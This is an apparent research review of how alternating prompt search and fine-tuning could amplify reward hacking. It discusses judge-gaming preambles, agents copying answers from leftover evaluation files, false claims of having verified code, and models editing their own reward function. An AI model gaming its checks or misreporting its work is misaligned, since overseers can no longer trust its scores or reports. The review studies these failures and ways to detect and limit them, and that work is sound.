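On Iris, Llama-2-7B scored 0.0% with the bare prompt and produced too few correct outputs for Soylu and colleagues to fine-tune it. After prompt search it scored 56.7%, and enough outputs passed the filter to make fine-tuning possible. The paper does not explain where the search found its first correct traces. In the current software, the search can begin by putting labelled examples in the prompt, as DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes. Prompt search made rare correct outputs common enough to train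 on, and it might do the same for a rare exploit.

No experiment ran for more than three phases, or one and a half rounds, which is too short to measure acceleration. Soylu and colleagues reshuffled the same training questions for every phase, whereas the worked model's steady growth required new inputs. They tested on new questions but scored the answers with the same metric they had optimised. That metric leaves less room for exploits than an LLM judge would, because a match with the reference answer is most of what the designers want on these tasks. Nobody audited the traces for the remaining exploits, such as lucky guesses, or measured diversity. Soylu and colleagues say they don't understand why both kinds of optimisation help, and they warn of unanticipated interactions between them.

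### Policy gradients instead of imitation

*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2026) replaced supervised training with mmGRPO, a version of GRPO for programs that make several calls. For each input, mmGRPO runs the program 12 times and groups the calls that play the same role, such as the second search query in each run. Each call receives its run's final score, and training makes the better-scoring calls in each group more likely. A false statement in a successful run therefore still earns credit, much as it does under BetterTogether's filter.

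The prompt step also changed to use a stronger optimiser, MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and examples together. The searched prompts then stay in place while the weights train for 750 steps, instead of being replaced by a vanilla prompt. Because the model trains with those prompts, the results don't show how much of what it learns would appear without them. The training objective also penalises KL divergence from a reference model, which limits drift, although Ziems and colleagues report task scores but not drift.

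The mmGRPO experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on three tasks with three seeds. Average scores were 66.3% without optimisation, 70.0% with prompt search, 71.2% with mmGRPO and 73.4% with prompt search followed by mmGRPO. The combination matched or beat mmGRPO alone in five of the six settings. These results add evidence that the two steps help each other, but each step ran only once, so they don't show what happens when the steps are repeated.

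One of the tasks, PAPILLON, is more exposed to exploits than anything in the 2024 study. A program removes private details from a user's request, sends the redacted version to a stronger outside model, and uses the reply to write its own response. An LLM judge scores both the quality of the response and the amount of private information leaked. Prompt search followed by mmGRPO raised Llama's score from 76.2% to 86.5% and Qwen's from 78.3% to 81.1%. The judge supplied the score for both training and evaluation, so some of these gains could come from exploiting the judge rather than from better responses or less leakage.

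Ziems and colleagues read some outputs from the fact-checking task, HoVer. The trained model wrote compact keyword queries instead of full questions, which suited the search engine, and it sometimes noted that a claim still lacked evidence. Both changes serve the intended task. But the researchers chose examples in which the trained program had retrieved more of the right pages than its rivals, so we can't tell from them how often the program gamed the metric.

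### Sequences of any length

In the current version of DSPy, the user writes the sequence of phases as a short string, with "p" for prompt search and "w" for weights, and can use any of the library's optimisers. Running ten rounds instead of one requires only a longer string, though it takes more compute. In the experiments by Ziems and colleagues, a single run of mmGRPO took 18.7 hours on two H100 processors, while prompt search took 1.4 hours on one.

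After each phase, DSPy scores the program on validation examples, by default a tenth of the training set, and at the end it returns the highest-scoring version. This rule would probably have rejected the 44.1% model, because the collapse lowered its score. An exploit raises the score, so the same rule would favour the version that used it most. The rule applies only at the end, so each phase starts from the previous phase's output even if that output scored worse. DSPy also attaches every intermediate version to the final program, so engineers could sample from each one and count exploits phase by phase without repeating the training.

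DSPy's default handling of prompts is less settled than the paper's. After fine-tuning, DSPy leaves the searched examples in the program unless the user tells it to remove them, and a developer left a comment in the code asking what the correct behaviour should be. Anyone studying whether an exploit has moved into the weights would have to remove the examples before testing, because the prompt alone could produce the exploit.

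DSPy's documentation cites results from Databricks, a data and AI company, which used GPT-4.1 to extract information from long business documents. Fine-tuning alone added 1.9 points, prompt search alone added 2.1, and the two together added 4.8. The documentation describes this as compounding, and the combined gain is 0.8 points larger than the sum of the separate gains. But these are benefits compounding within one pass, and the documentation gives no margin of error.

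Like many newer optimisers, the one in the Databricks pipeline rewrites instructions. According to DSPy's *Optimizers* guide, rewritten instructions tend to carry over to new inputs, while searched examples tend to overfit the training set. An exploit written into the instructions would probably carry over too. The 2024 search could only show the code reviewer past reviews in which it had already claimed to verify the code, but an optimiser that writes instructions can tell it to make that claim every time.

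## A prompt optimiser that learned its judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar exploit, found in production by an optimiser that writes instructions. The paper covers several months of automatic prompt revision for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code assessment. In one case, a revised prompt raised an LLM judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. The loop never trained the model, so the case covers only the prompt-search half of a round.

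### How the score rose

The compliance systems read a clause from a contract, decide whether it breaks a policy, quote the offending text and explain the problem. Human reviewers had already done the same for the test clauses. A program compared the systems' decisions with the reviewers' and measured how much their quotations overlapped, while an LLM judge decided whether their explanations were equivalent.

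Wahi's system, PROCTOR, splits prompt revision among several models. One diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the wording of the change. A coordinating agent runs mechanical checks, tests the change and keeps it unless the pass rate on the training cases falls.

The judge sometimes rejected correct explanations that lacked particular terms. For example, one system flagged a revenue target in a services agreement because the contractor could not control the outcome, while the human reviewer had flagged it because the clause belonged in a different type of contract. Both reasons were valid, but the judge failed the system's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The search got around such failures by adding a fixed preamble full of the judge's vocabulary to every explanation.

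Some of the explanations that passed as a result may have been correct all along. Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording and points to unchanged precision, the share of reported defects that are real. But precision measures the decisions, so people would have to grade the newly accepted explanations to find out how many were sound. Either way, the judge's verdict probably became less informative, because a poor explanation can include the preamble as easily as a good one.

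The paper gives no figure for precision and no case counts for the two pass rates. The suites that scored explanations had between 9 and 19 cases each, so 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. If both figures come from one suite, the judge scored different numbers of explanations before and after, and part of the rise may come from a change in which cases it scored.

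This is one author's account of production systems that outsiders can't rerun. All the models came from one proprietary family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and Wahi warns that the incidents don't show how common each failure is. Wahi also wrote the framework paper that cites this case, so it doesn't add a second observation.

Some separate evidence suggests that prompt optimisers game their criteria, and that the rate depends on the optimiser. *PrefPO* (2026) used an LLM judge to look for gaming in prompts for IFEval-Hard, a set of instruction-following tasks. The judge flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts using a language model's written criticism, and 37% of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including a request for startup ideas for developing regions that had to be answered in English, which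 the judge considered an unnecessary restriction. The line between gaming and ordinary clarification is therefore blurred, but not enough to explain a rate of 86%.

### What fine-tuning would inherit

Wahi did not fine-tune a model on the gamed explanations, so their effect on the weights can only be inferred. If a pipeline had trained on the accepted explanations, nearly all of them would have contained the preamble, because the prompt always required it. In the odds model, the exploit started out rare and the filter gradually made it more common. Here, prompt search would make the exploit almost universal before the filter ran, so the first training phase could teach it at full strength.

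The round would also look productive because the pipeline would keep about 80 of 100 sampled explanations instead of 23, giving the model about three and a half times as many training examples. If the filter also checked the decision and the quotation, those examples might teach the model some real skill along with the preamble.

If the pipeline paired the explanations with the bare prompt, the model could learn to write the preamble unasked. The next search could then drop the instruction without lowering the score, and a search that favoured shorter prompts would do so. The final prompt would no longer ask for the preamble, but the explanations would still contain it, and restoring the original prompt would not remove it.

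Other exploits would transfer less easily than the preamble, which would help wherever the same judge did the scoring. In early runs, some of Wahi's agents copied the expected answers from files left over from previous evaluations. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% for the same system without file access. Fine-tuning on the copied answers might teach a model to memorise them or to look for similar files, but neither would help with new contracts in a workspace without answers.

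One of the 47 cases exposed the copying because its expected answer absurdly treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so a perfect score was evidence of cheating. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. They would not catch the vocabulary exploit, which needs no access to the answers.

### Flawed metrics and lucky scores

The preamble would raise the score on new contracts too, because the flaw is in the judge. A prompt can also score well by luck on the cases in an evaluation set, but that gain tends to disappear on new cases. Collecting more data reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix a flawed metric.

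Incorrect labels are another flaw in the metric. One of Wahi's programs converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular text string. When the string was missing, the program marked the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation, so an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses became a compliant example. The system correctly reported the omission, the judge counted the report as a false alarm, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Removing these correct rules raised the score. A larger evaluation set from the same program would contain the same error.

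Fine-tuning could make this loss harder to reverse. Without the tax rules in its prompt, the model would probably report missing tax clauses less often, even in contracts with correct labels. The filter could discard the resulting wrong answers but not replace them with right ones, so the training data would contain few examples of correctly reporting a missing tax clause.

Luck probably played a larger part when Wahi tuned a judge of code quality. The judge rated directories of code from 1 to 5, and a loop revised its prompt to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. The judge gave the exact reference score to 80% of the 15 directories in the tuning set and, with the same prompt, to 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its ratings of the original 15 stayed the same, it matched 41% of the other 39.

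A judge with a true agreement rate of 51.9% would match at least 12 of 15 directories about 2.5% of the time. If a loop tried ten such judges with independent errors, at least one would do so about 22% of the time. The comparison is also confounded, because senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The judge may have agreed less with that model than with the engineers.

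Wahi also tried to improve the judge using all 54 directories. Four revisions to the rubric and its instructions produced agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. The paper presents this as the only reliable gain, but it comes from a single run and amounts to three more directories than the original rubric matched.

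A small holdout gives little evidence about overfitting. In Wahi's largest suite, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two extra passes, on 19 held-out cases. PROCTOR has no holdout for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

### Testing changes on a reused evaluation set

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose REUSE, a way to control gains that come from luck. It decides whether a proposed change should replace the current version of an AI system, and it can use the same evaluation set every round.

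The Bonferroni correction, one of several for testing many candidates, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 100 tests with a total allowance of 5% get 0.05% each. This works only if each test is valid on its own, which normally requires that nobody used the evaluation set to design the candidates. A search loop breaks that condition when it writes new candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored on the same set.

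Suppose a search tries 100 small changes that have no real effect. By luck, about 50 of them raise the score slightly, and the search combines them into one candidate. If the lucky effects are independent, similar in size and additive, the combined candidate will score about 5.6 standard errors above the current system without being any better. A Bonferroni correction for all 101 tests would require only about 3.3 standard errors, so it would accept this candidate. The correction fails because the search built the candidate from noise in the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues use a related construction to prove that promotion thresholds must rise as a search continues.

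REUSE limits what the search can learn. The search may use separate development data freely, but from the evaluation set it learns only which candidate, if any, won promotion in each round. Later candidates can still depend on the evaluation set through those decisions. However, for any given sequence of decisions, the development data and the search's random choices determine the next candidates, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE therefore divides its error allowance among the tests that could arise under every possible sequence, including sequences that never happen. The allowance for one candidate is

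δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

where α is the error rate for the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of earlier promotions and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place the promotions among the earlier rounds. With eight candidates per round and two promotions in the first nine rounds, there are 36 ways to place the promotions and 64 combinations of winners, which makes 2,304 possible histories. If α is 5%, each candidate in round ten gets an allowance of about two in a billion.

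For pass-or-fail tasks, each test uses only the cases where exactly one of the candidate and the current system succeeds. A candidate that is no better would win at most half of these on average. REUSE calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would produce at least as many wins. In the standard version, the candidate passes if that probability is no more than half of δ, and REUSE uses the other half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If the two systems differ on 100 cases, the candidate needs 67 wins in round one but 80 in round ten after two promotions. When several candidates pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest gain.

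The rule guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run improves the score on the underlying distribution of tasks. The evaluation sample must be random and have played no part in development, and the search must receive no information from that sample except the promotion decisions. Sun and colleagues' rule covers changes to weights as well as prompts, so engineers could also apply it after a fine-tuning phase, provided the evaluation cases never enter the training data.

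Because of the strict thresholds, REUSE misses small improvements. With 2,000 evaluation cases and systems that differ on 10% of them, the smallest gain it can reliably detect, by the paper's formula, is about 2.7 percentage points in round one and 4.5 in the round-ten example.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. They measured real improvement on 50,000 separate examples and counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on those examples. The table gives totals for 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 cases.

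| Promotion rule | False promotions / all promotions | Average final improvement on separate examples |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain on the evaluation set | 75 / 390 | 7.04 points |
| Largest gain, editing one of the four best versions so far | 89 / 429 | 6.72 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 0 / 38 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 points |

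These results support REUSE but don't show that its advantage came from how it handles adaptive candidates. The Bonferroni rule didn't account for adaptivity and still made no false promotions, though it accepted far fewer real improvements. Some of REUSE's advantage probably came from screening changes on development data before using the evaluation set. In a later test with ten runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that used the evaluation set every round also avoided false promotions, but it accepted just 30 changes in 30 runs.

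False promotions did little lasting damage in this experiment. The rule that always took the largest gain matched REUSE by the end, and the evaluation set overstated its final improvement by only 0.43 points.

REUSE can't detect a flawed metric, because it defines improvement as a higher score on the same metric. On Wahi's small suites, the preamble would probably have failed the test for lack of data. With eight candidates in round one, REUSE requires at least 11 wins if there are no losses, and a rise from 23.1% to 80.0% on 15 cases means about nine extra passes. On 100 cases, the preamble would pass easily. A larger evaluation set would therefore make REUSE more likely to promote the exploit. Its guarantee would still hold, because the preamble does raise the judge's score on new contracts.

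### Finding the exploit in text and in weights

Wahi's framework compares optimisation through weights, selection and persistent text such as a saved prompt. An engineer can compare two versions of a prompt, spot the instruction to add a preamble and restore the old version. With selection, the engineer can examine the candidates and the scorer's choices. Fine-tuning produces new weights, which the engineer can inspect but not easily interpret. The weights contain no written instruction to delete, so the engineer would have to look for the preamble in the model's outputs.

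A model's behaviour is hard to predict even when its prompt is readable. In six of the incidents Wahi logged, the Teacher approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. In another incident, an instruction to avoid file tools fixed only two of four failing cases because it came after an emphatic command to read a file. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed at the top and explicitly given priority.

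For the same reason, a limit on edits is not a limit on drift. PROCTOR normally allows two instruction edits and one new example per revision, but a few words can change every output. If 23.1% and 80.0% were the true pass rates on the same distribution of cases, the KL divergence between the new outputs and the old ones would be at least

0.800 · ln(0.800/0.231) + 0.200 · ln(0.200/0.769) ≈ 0.72 nats

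however short the edit was. This is the divergence between the pass-or-fail results alone, and the full outputs must differ by at least as much.

In an alternating loop, the readable evidence may also disappear if a later search drops the instruction. Engineers could preserve it by keeping every prompt version and a sample of outputs from each round. Comparing those outputs with the original model's explanations under the bare prompt would expose the preamble, whereas comparing accepted and rejected explanations from the same round might not, because nearly all of them would contain it.

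## Training on prompted outputs without the prompt

Context distillation can move a prompted habit, such as the preamble in Wahi's compliance system, into the weights because training pushes hardest on outputs that are unlikely under the bare prompt. Suppose the code reviewer writes "I have verified every code path" with probability 0.90 under the searched prompt and 0.01 under the bare one. Supervised training raises the log-probability of each accepted output, and its push on the model's raw score for a choice is 1 − p, where p is that choice's current probability. The push towards the line is therefore 0.10 if the training example includes the searched prompt and 0.99, about ten times as large, if it uses the bare one.

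BetterTogether swaps the prompts this way before supervised training. P²O, a newer method, swaps them during reinforcement learning, which it alternates with prompt search for ten epochs (passes through the training questions).

### How P²O updates the weights

In *P²O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models on mathematics questions that the models almost never solve. Models learn little from such questions under GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all six sampled answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the question contributes nothing to training.

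P²O counts a question as hard if at most one of its six answers is correct. In the next epoch, it adds a template of instructions and hints to that question before sampling answers, then updates the weights in the direction

g = Σ(ordinary x) E[A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)] + Σ(hard x) E[A(x, ỹ) · ∇ log π(ỹ | x)]

Here x is the bare question, π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing y given x, and A is the advantage. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of y. The model samples y from the bare question and ỹ from the question with its template, but both terms use the probability under the bare question. If an answer that the template made possible scored above average, it becomes more likely without the template. Below-average answers become less likely.

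After each epoch, the weights stay fixed while GEPA, a prompt optimiser, revises the templates. A language model reads failed answers along with the checker's feedback and proposes a new template. If the new template beats the old one on a small batch of hard questions, GEPA keeps it and scores it on held-out hard questions. GEPA drops a template only if another does at least as well on every held-out question and better on at least one, so templates that help with a few unusual questions can survive. The final set usually has 15 to 25 templates, and the six answers to one question can each use a different template.

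Lu and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks without any template. The table gives average accuracy when an untrained copy of the model wrote the templates. The last column is for a version without the Context Ratio Mask, a safeguard explained below.

| Model and training questions | GRPO | P²O | P²O without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath-5K | 54.8% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
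| Qwen3-8B, DeepMath-5K | 59.2% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepScaler-5K | 60.5% | 64.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepScaler-5K | 61.7% | 65.6% | 62.2% |

Extra sampling doesn't explain the gain on DeepMath-5K. GRPO with eight answers per question uses as many samples as P²O, counting P²O's prompt search, and it reached 54.9%. The gain on DeepScaler-5K is less certain, because GRPO scored 60.5% there with six answers per question but only 56.4% with eight. A gap of four points can therefore arise between runs for no obvious reason.

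In one comparison on DeepScaler-5K, P²O outperformed GRPO only when the prompt template was removed before training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% when P²O trained it on answers paired with the bare question, 55.6% when the question kept its template, and 60.5% with GRPO. Lu and colleagues attribute the lowest score to the model's dependence on templates that were missing at test time. An exploit trained together with its prompt might likewise show up much less when that prompt is absent.

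### How much of a prompt's effect transfers

Training on outputs from a higher-scoring prompt does not necessarily improve the model more. Lu and colleagues also let a much stronger model, Kimi-K2, write the templates. After the first epoch on DeepMath-5K, Kimi-K2's templates averaged 24.4% on the held-out hard questions, while those written by the copy of the model averaged 16.2%. But the final model averaged 57.9% on the benchmarks when trained with Kimi-K2's templates and 64.2% when trained with self-written ones. They suggest that the stronger templates elicited reasoning too far from what the model could already produce.

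If they are right, the exploits that transfer best would be those the model already nearly uses. A stock phrase such as "I have verified every code path" needs no new ability, so it should transfer easily. The worked model's assumption of full transfer is therefore more plausible for a stock phrase than for an elaborate way of deceiving the judge.

P²O's progress measures don't directly show how much the weights absorbed. The number of intractable questions fell steadily over training, but P²O tests whether a question is still hard using answers sampled with its template, if it had one. A question can therefore leave the hard set because its template works, even if the model would still fail without it.

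Lu and colleagues also report that templates produced correct answers to 202 of 559 questions on which all six bare answers had failed. They picked those questions because the bare answers failed, so six more bare answers would probably have solved some of them too. Across all 1,980 questions in the hard set, where this bias doesn't arise, templates raised average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.0%. A bare accuracy of 47.7% is high for questions selected as hard, probably because the model had improved since P²O selected them and because some of the original failures were bad luck.

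### The Context Ratio Mask

An answer written with a template can contain text that makes little sense without it. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. The template includes a fact about regular tetrahedra, and the model's correct answer introduces that fact with the words "From the template". Training on this answer with only the question as the prompt would teach the model to cite a template that isn't in the prompt.

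The Context Ratio Mask limits such training. P²O divides each token's probability given the bare question by its probability given the question with the template, and ignores the token in training if the ratio is below 0.01 or above 10. The ratio for the word "template" would probably be below 0.01, though the paper doesn't give the ratios for this example.

These bounds would not reliably stop an exploit. In the code reviewer example, the claim about verification has a ratio of 0.01/0.90, or about 0.011, and just passes. If the bare probability were 0.001, the ratio would be about 0.001 and the mask would drop the token that begins the claim. An exploit spread over many small choices could still pass. If each of ten tokens is half as likely without the prompt, the whole passage is about a thousand times less likely, but every token's ratio is 0.5. The mask also recomputes the ratios as the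 model changes, so an exploit that earlier rounds have made more common under the bare prompt becomes easier to train.

Tightening the bounds to 0.8 and 1.2 lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark average after training on DeepMath-5K to 58.3%, compared with 64.0% under the standard bounds and 61.3% with no mask. The model seems to have learned much of what was useful from tokens whose probability the template changed substantially, and the ratio can't distinguish these tokens from ones that reflect an exploit.

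In a run on DeepScaler-5K with Kimi-K2's templates, training without the mask performed about as well as training with it for most of the run, then collapsed. Lu and colleagues blame rare, extreme ratios that built up into unstable updates. The collapse does not show that the model had found an exploit, because a successful exploit would have raised the reward, which was 1 only if the final answer was in the required format and matched the correct one. The 4-billion-parameter model trained without the mask in that setting still scored 65.2% on the benchmarks, against 64.0% with the mask, probably because Lu and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint that did best on development data rather than the last one.

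They also argue that the templates contain strategies rather than leaked answers. The model that wrote the templates was typically given fewer than 300 of the 1,680 hard questions available for this, and accuracy rose on benchmarks that the search never used. This is good evidence against memorised answers, but it doesn't rule out bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, which could pass here as it did in BetterTogether. They also claim that GEPA keeps a template only if it helps on held-out questions, but under their pseudocode a useless template could survive by solving one such question by luck.

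### Filtering out every exploit

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether removing every exploit from the training data prevents the transfer. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct solution fails that test, so to pass them all the model has to special-case its program, for example by returning the wrong expected answer for that input.

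They sampled solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and 28% of the solutions were exploits. To build an exploit-free training set, they sampled ten solutions per problem and selected honest ones. They then used an LLM judge to filter out remaining exploits and read many of the results themselves. Azarbal removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

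One copy of GPT-4o-mini was trained on these solutions without the system prompt, and a control copy was trained on the same solutions with it. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained without the prompt exploited the tests significantly more often than the original model, while the control did so less often. Both copies learned from the same honest solutions, so the solutions alone can't explain the increase. The difference came from pairing them with a more innocent prompt than the one used to generate them.

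In the odds model, a filter that rejects every exploiting output eliminates the exploit after one round. The odds model treats each output as either entirely honest or entirely exploiting. In this experiment, however, the solutions also included the reasoning the language model wrote before its code, and the filter judged only the code. Half of the accepted solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. For example, one task was to return the largest of three numbers. The language model wrote that a test expected the wrong number and that it would favour the first argument to pass that test, but its code correctly returned the largest.

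Such reasoning is already likely under the system prompt, so training on it with the prompt attached changes little. It is less likely under the bare prompt, and training on it there makes it more common. The model is then more likely to start a new problem by thinking about how to satisfy the tests, and this reasoning need not lead to an honest program. Azarbal and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not test it by training on the code alone. Azarbal agreed in a reply to a reader that this would be a valuable experiment.

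Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. This works mainly between models with the same starting weights, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the solutions from GPT-4o-mini. Training without the system prompt made GPT-4o exploit more often, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, exploit less often. Every model still exploited more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

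The mixed results also suggest that accumulation has a limit. One reader proposed that the honest endings matter more for a model that already exploits often, and the suspicious reasoning matters more for one that rarely does. If so, repeating the procedure with a perfect filter might move the exploit rate to some middle level and keep it there. But Azarbal and colleagues ran only one round, and the models differed in more than their starting exploit rates.

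Azarbal and colleagues also report that training without the prompt on honest solutions produced nearly as much exploitation as training with the prompt on nothing but exploits. A reader objected that this comparison exaggerates the effect, because a model trained on exploits with the prompt attached may learn to exploit only when told to. The comparison with the control trained on the same honest solutions avoids that problem. The result comes from a small dataset and one kind of programming task, plus a multiple-choice variant. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models exploit their rewards today.

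### Inviting the exploit during training

If an exploit spreads when the training prompt invites it less strongly than the sampling prompt did, a training prompt that invites it more strongly might limit the spread. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on fixed training sets by adding a system prompt that asked for an unwanted trait, fine-tuning the model as usual, and removing the prompt for testing.

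In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new prompts in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capital letters instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalisation. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour, which fits the 1 − p calculation for the code reviewer.

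Tan and colleagues also tested the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misbehavior in three settings, including one with training examples of reward exploitation. But the models still showed the narrow faults without the prompt. They suggest this is because the prompt described general malice rather than the particular fault. A vague warning about dishonesty would therefore be a poor way to remove the code reviewer's false claim, and an instruction that described the claim might work better.

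The prompt's wording also matters. For insecure code, a prompt that described subtle errors worked, while a similar prompt that left them out did not. Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, reports that prompts which elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. Measuring this requires no training, so engineers can compare many prompts with little compute. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes cases in which the prompts often failed to elicit the trait, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Some traits in its experiments were hard to elicit with any of the prompts used. The method can also suppress useful behaviour. The instruction about Spanish weakened the learning of capital letters in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

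When prompt search finds an exploit, it also finds a prompt that produces it, so the elicitation problem doesn't arise. But if the pipeline keeps the whole searched prompt during training, it may lose the transfer that made P²O work. The more promising option is to remove the useful instructions before training and keep the one that elicits the exploit. For Wahi's system, this would mean keeping the request for the preamble during training. Engineers would first have to recognise that request as a problem. The proposal is also an extrapolation from Tan and colleagues' experiments, which had no prompt search.

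Even if inoculation worked, the next search could bring the exploit back, because the metric would still reward it and an inoculated model may still produce it when asked. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misbehaviour, which it didn't ask for, in models trained with a different inoculation prompt.

### Following one exploit over several rounds

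A short search found no experiment that follows one named exploit through several rounds of prompt search and fine-tuning. P²O alternates between the two for enough rounds, but Lu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than an exploit. Azarbal and colleagues measured an exploit but used only one handwritten prompt and one training phase.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, came closest. They used a curriculum of five tasks in which the model can get a high reward only by gaming it. The early tasks involve flattery, later ones altering a checklist to hide unfinished work, and in the last the model can edit its own reward function. They let GPT-4o-mini attempt a task, see its reward, reflect and try again, up to five times in one conversation, rather than searching for a reusable prompt. They fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts before moving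 it to the next task, and used the last task only as a test.

The search within the conversation found exploits that ordinary sampling missed. On the second checklist task, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 2% of conversations with reflection but in none of 10,000 single attempts. After training on successful attempts from the earlier tasks, the model edited its reward function on the final task without any reflection in two of three runs, though very rarely. This never happened in the comparison runs, which trained on successful single attempts, or when the original model used reflection without training.

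These results suggest that later exploits can depend on earlier ones, but the comparison is uneven. Two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early because they produced too few successes to train on, so those models never learned from the later tasks. The task also changed at every stage, so the runs can't show whether the share of any one exploit grew from round to round. Every accepted attempt was an exploit, so there were no honest successes for the filter to select.

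*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) provides the missing measurement by tracking exploits during training, but it does not alternate prompt search with fine-tuning. It trains models for 300 steps of GRPO with an LLM judge as the only reward. Every ten steps, the model answers 100 test problems twice, and the researchers count the wrong answers that use each kind of exploit and still pass the judge. They date an exploit's onset to the first of two consecutive checks at which its share of answers is at least five percentage points above its starting level.

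The same count would work after each phase of an alternating loop, but 200 answers are too few to show the earliest growth. If the code reviewer's exploit grew as in the worked model and every exploiting review was wrong, the exploit would first be detectable by this rule in round three with selection alone, and in round two with both selection and prompt search. An increase from 1% to 2% in the first round would add only about two exploiting reviews out of 200, which could easily be chance.

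## WHALE: how long each phase should run

An alternating loop also needs a schedule. A long phase gives the weights or the prompt more time to fit a version of the other that will soon change, while a short phase leads to a switch based on little evidence. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules, one of which ran for at least 18 rounds. Its search revises the whole harness, which is the program that writes a language model's prompts, runs its tools, chooses what it sees next and ends the session. *Co-Harness* (2026) also alternates between harness and weights.

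### One round of WHALE

Kim and colleagues want to maximise

J(θ, h) = E[R(x, τ)]

where θ stands for the model's weights, h for the harness and x for a task. The trajectory τ is the full record of an attempt, including tool calls and their results. The check R gives 1 if the final outcome is correct and 0 otherwise, so J is the average pass rate. Each round first trains the weights under the current harness, then searches for a better harness for the new weights:

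θₖ₊₁ = train(θₖ under hₖ)

hₖ₊₁ = search(from hₖ, under θₖ₊₁)

The weight phase is rejection-sampling fine-tuning in small steps. WHALE samples eight attempts from the model at each of 256 tasks, trains the model once on the successful ones, and then uses the new weights for the next 256 tasks. The harness's prompts stay in the training examples, so WHALE, unlike BetterTogether and P²O, doesn't train the model to behave the same way without them.

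In the search phase, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes three new ones per iteration. Each new harness gets one attempt at each of 256 tasks reserved for the search. The phase ends by adopting the highest-scoring harness, which can be the one it started with. The search is not allowed to change the model, the check or the reference answers.

The experiments covered three domains. In question answering, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters searches Wikipedia, and GPT-5.4-mini judges whether its answer matches a reference. In mathematics, the same model can run Python code, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. In chess, a 4-billion-parameter model has to find every move in a puzzle's solution. The main schedule consisted of 0.6 epochs of training and six iterations of prompt search per round. The table gives average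 accuracy over eight attempts per test item.

| What changes | Question answering | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.29% | 0.42% | 19.82% |
| Weights only | 38.27% | 15.42% | 22.17% |
| Weights and prompts | 35.34% | 17.92% | 25.68% |
| Weights and whole harness | 48.34% | 24.79% | 29.83% |

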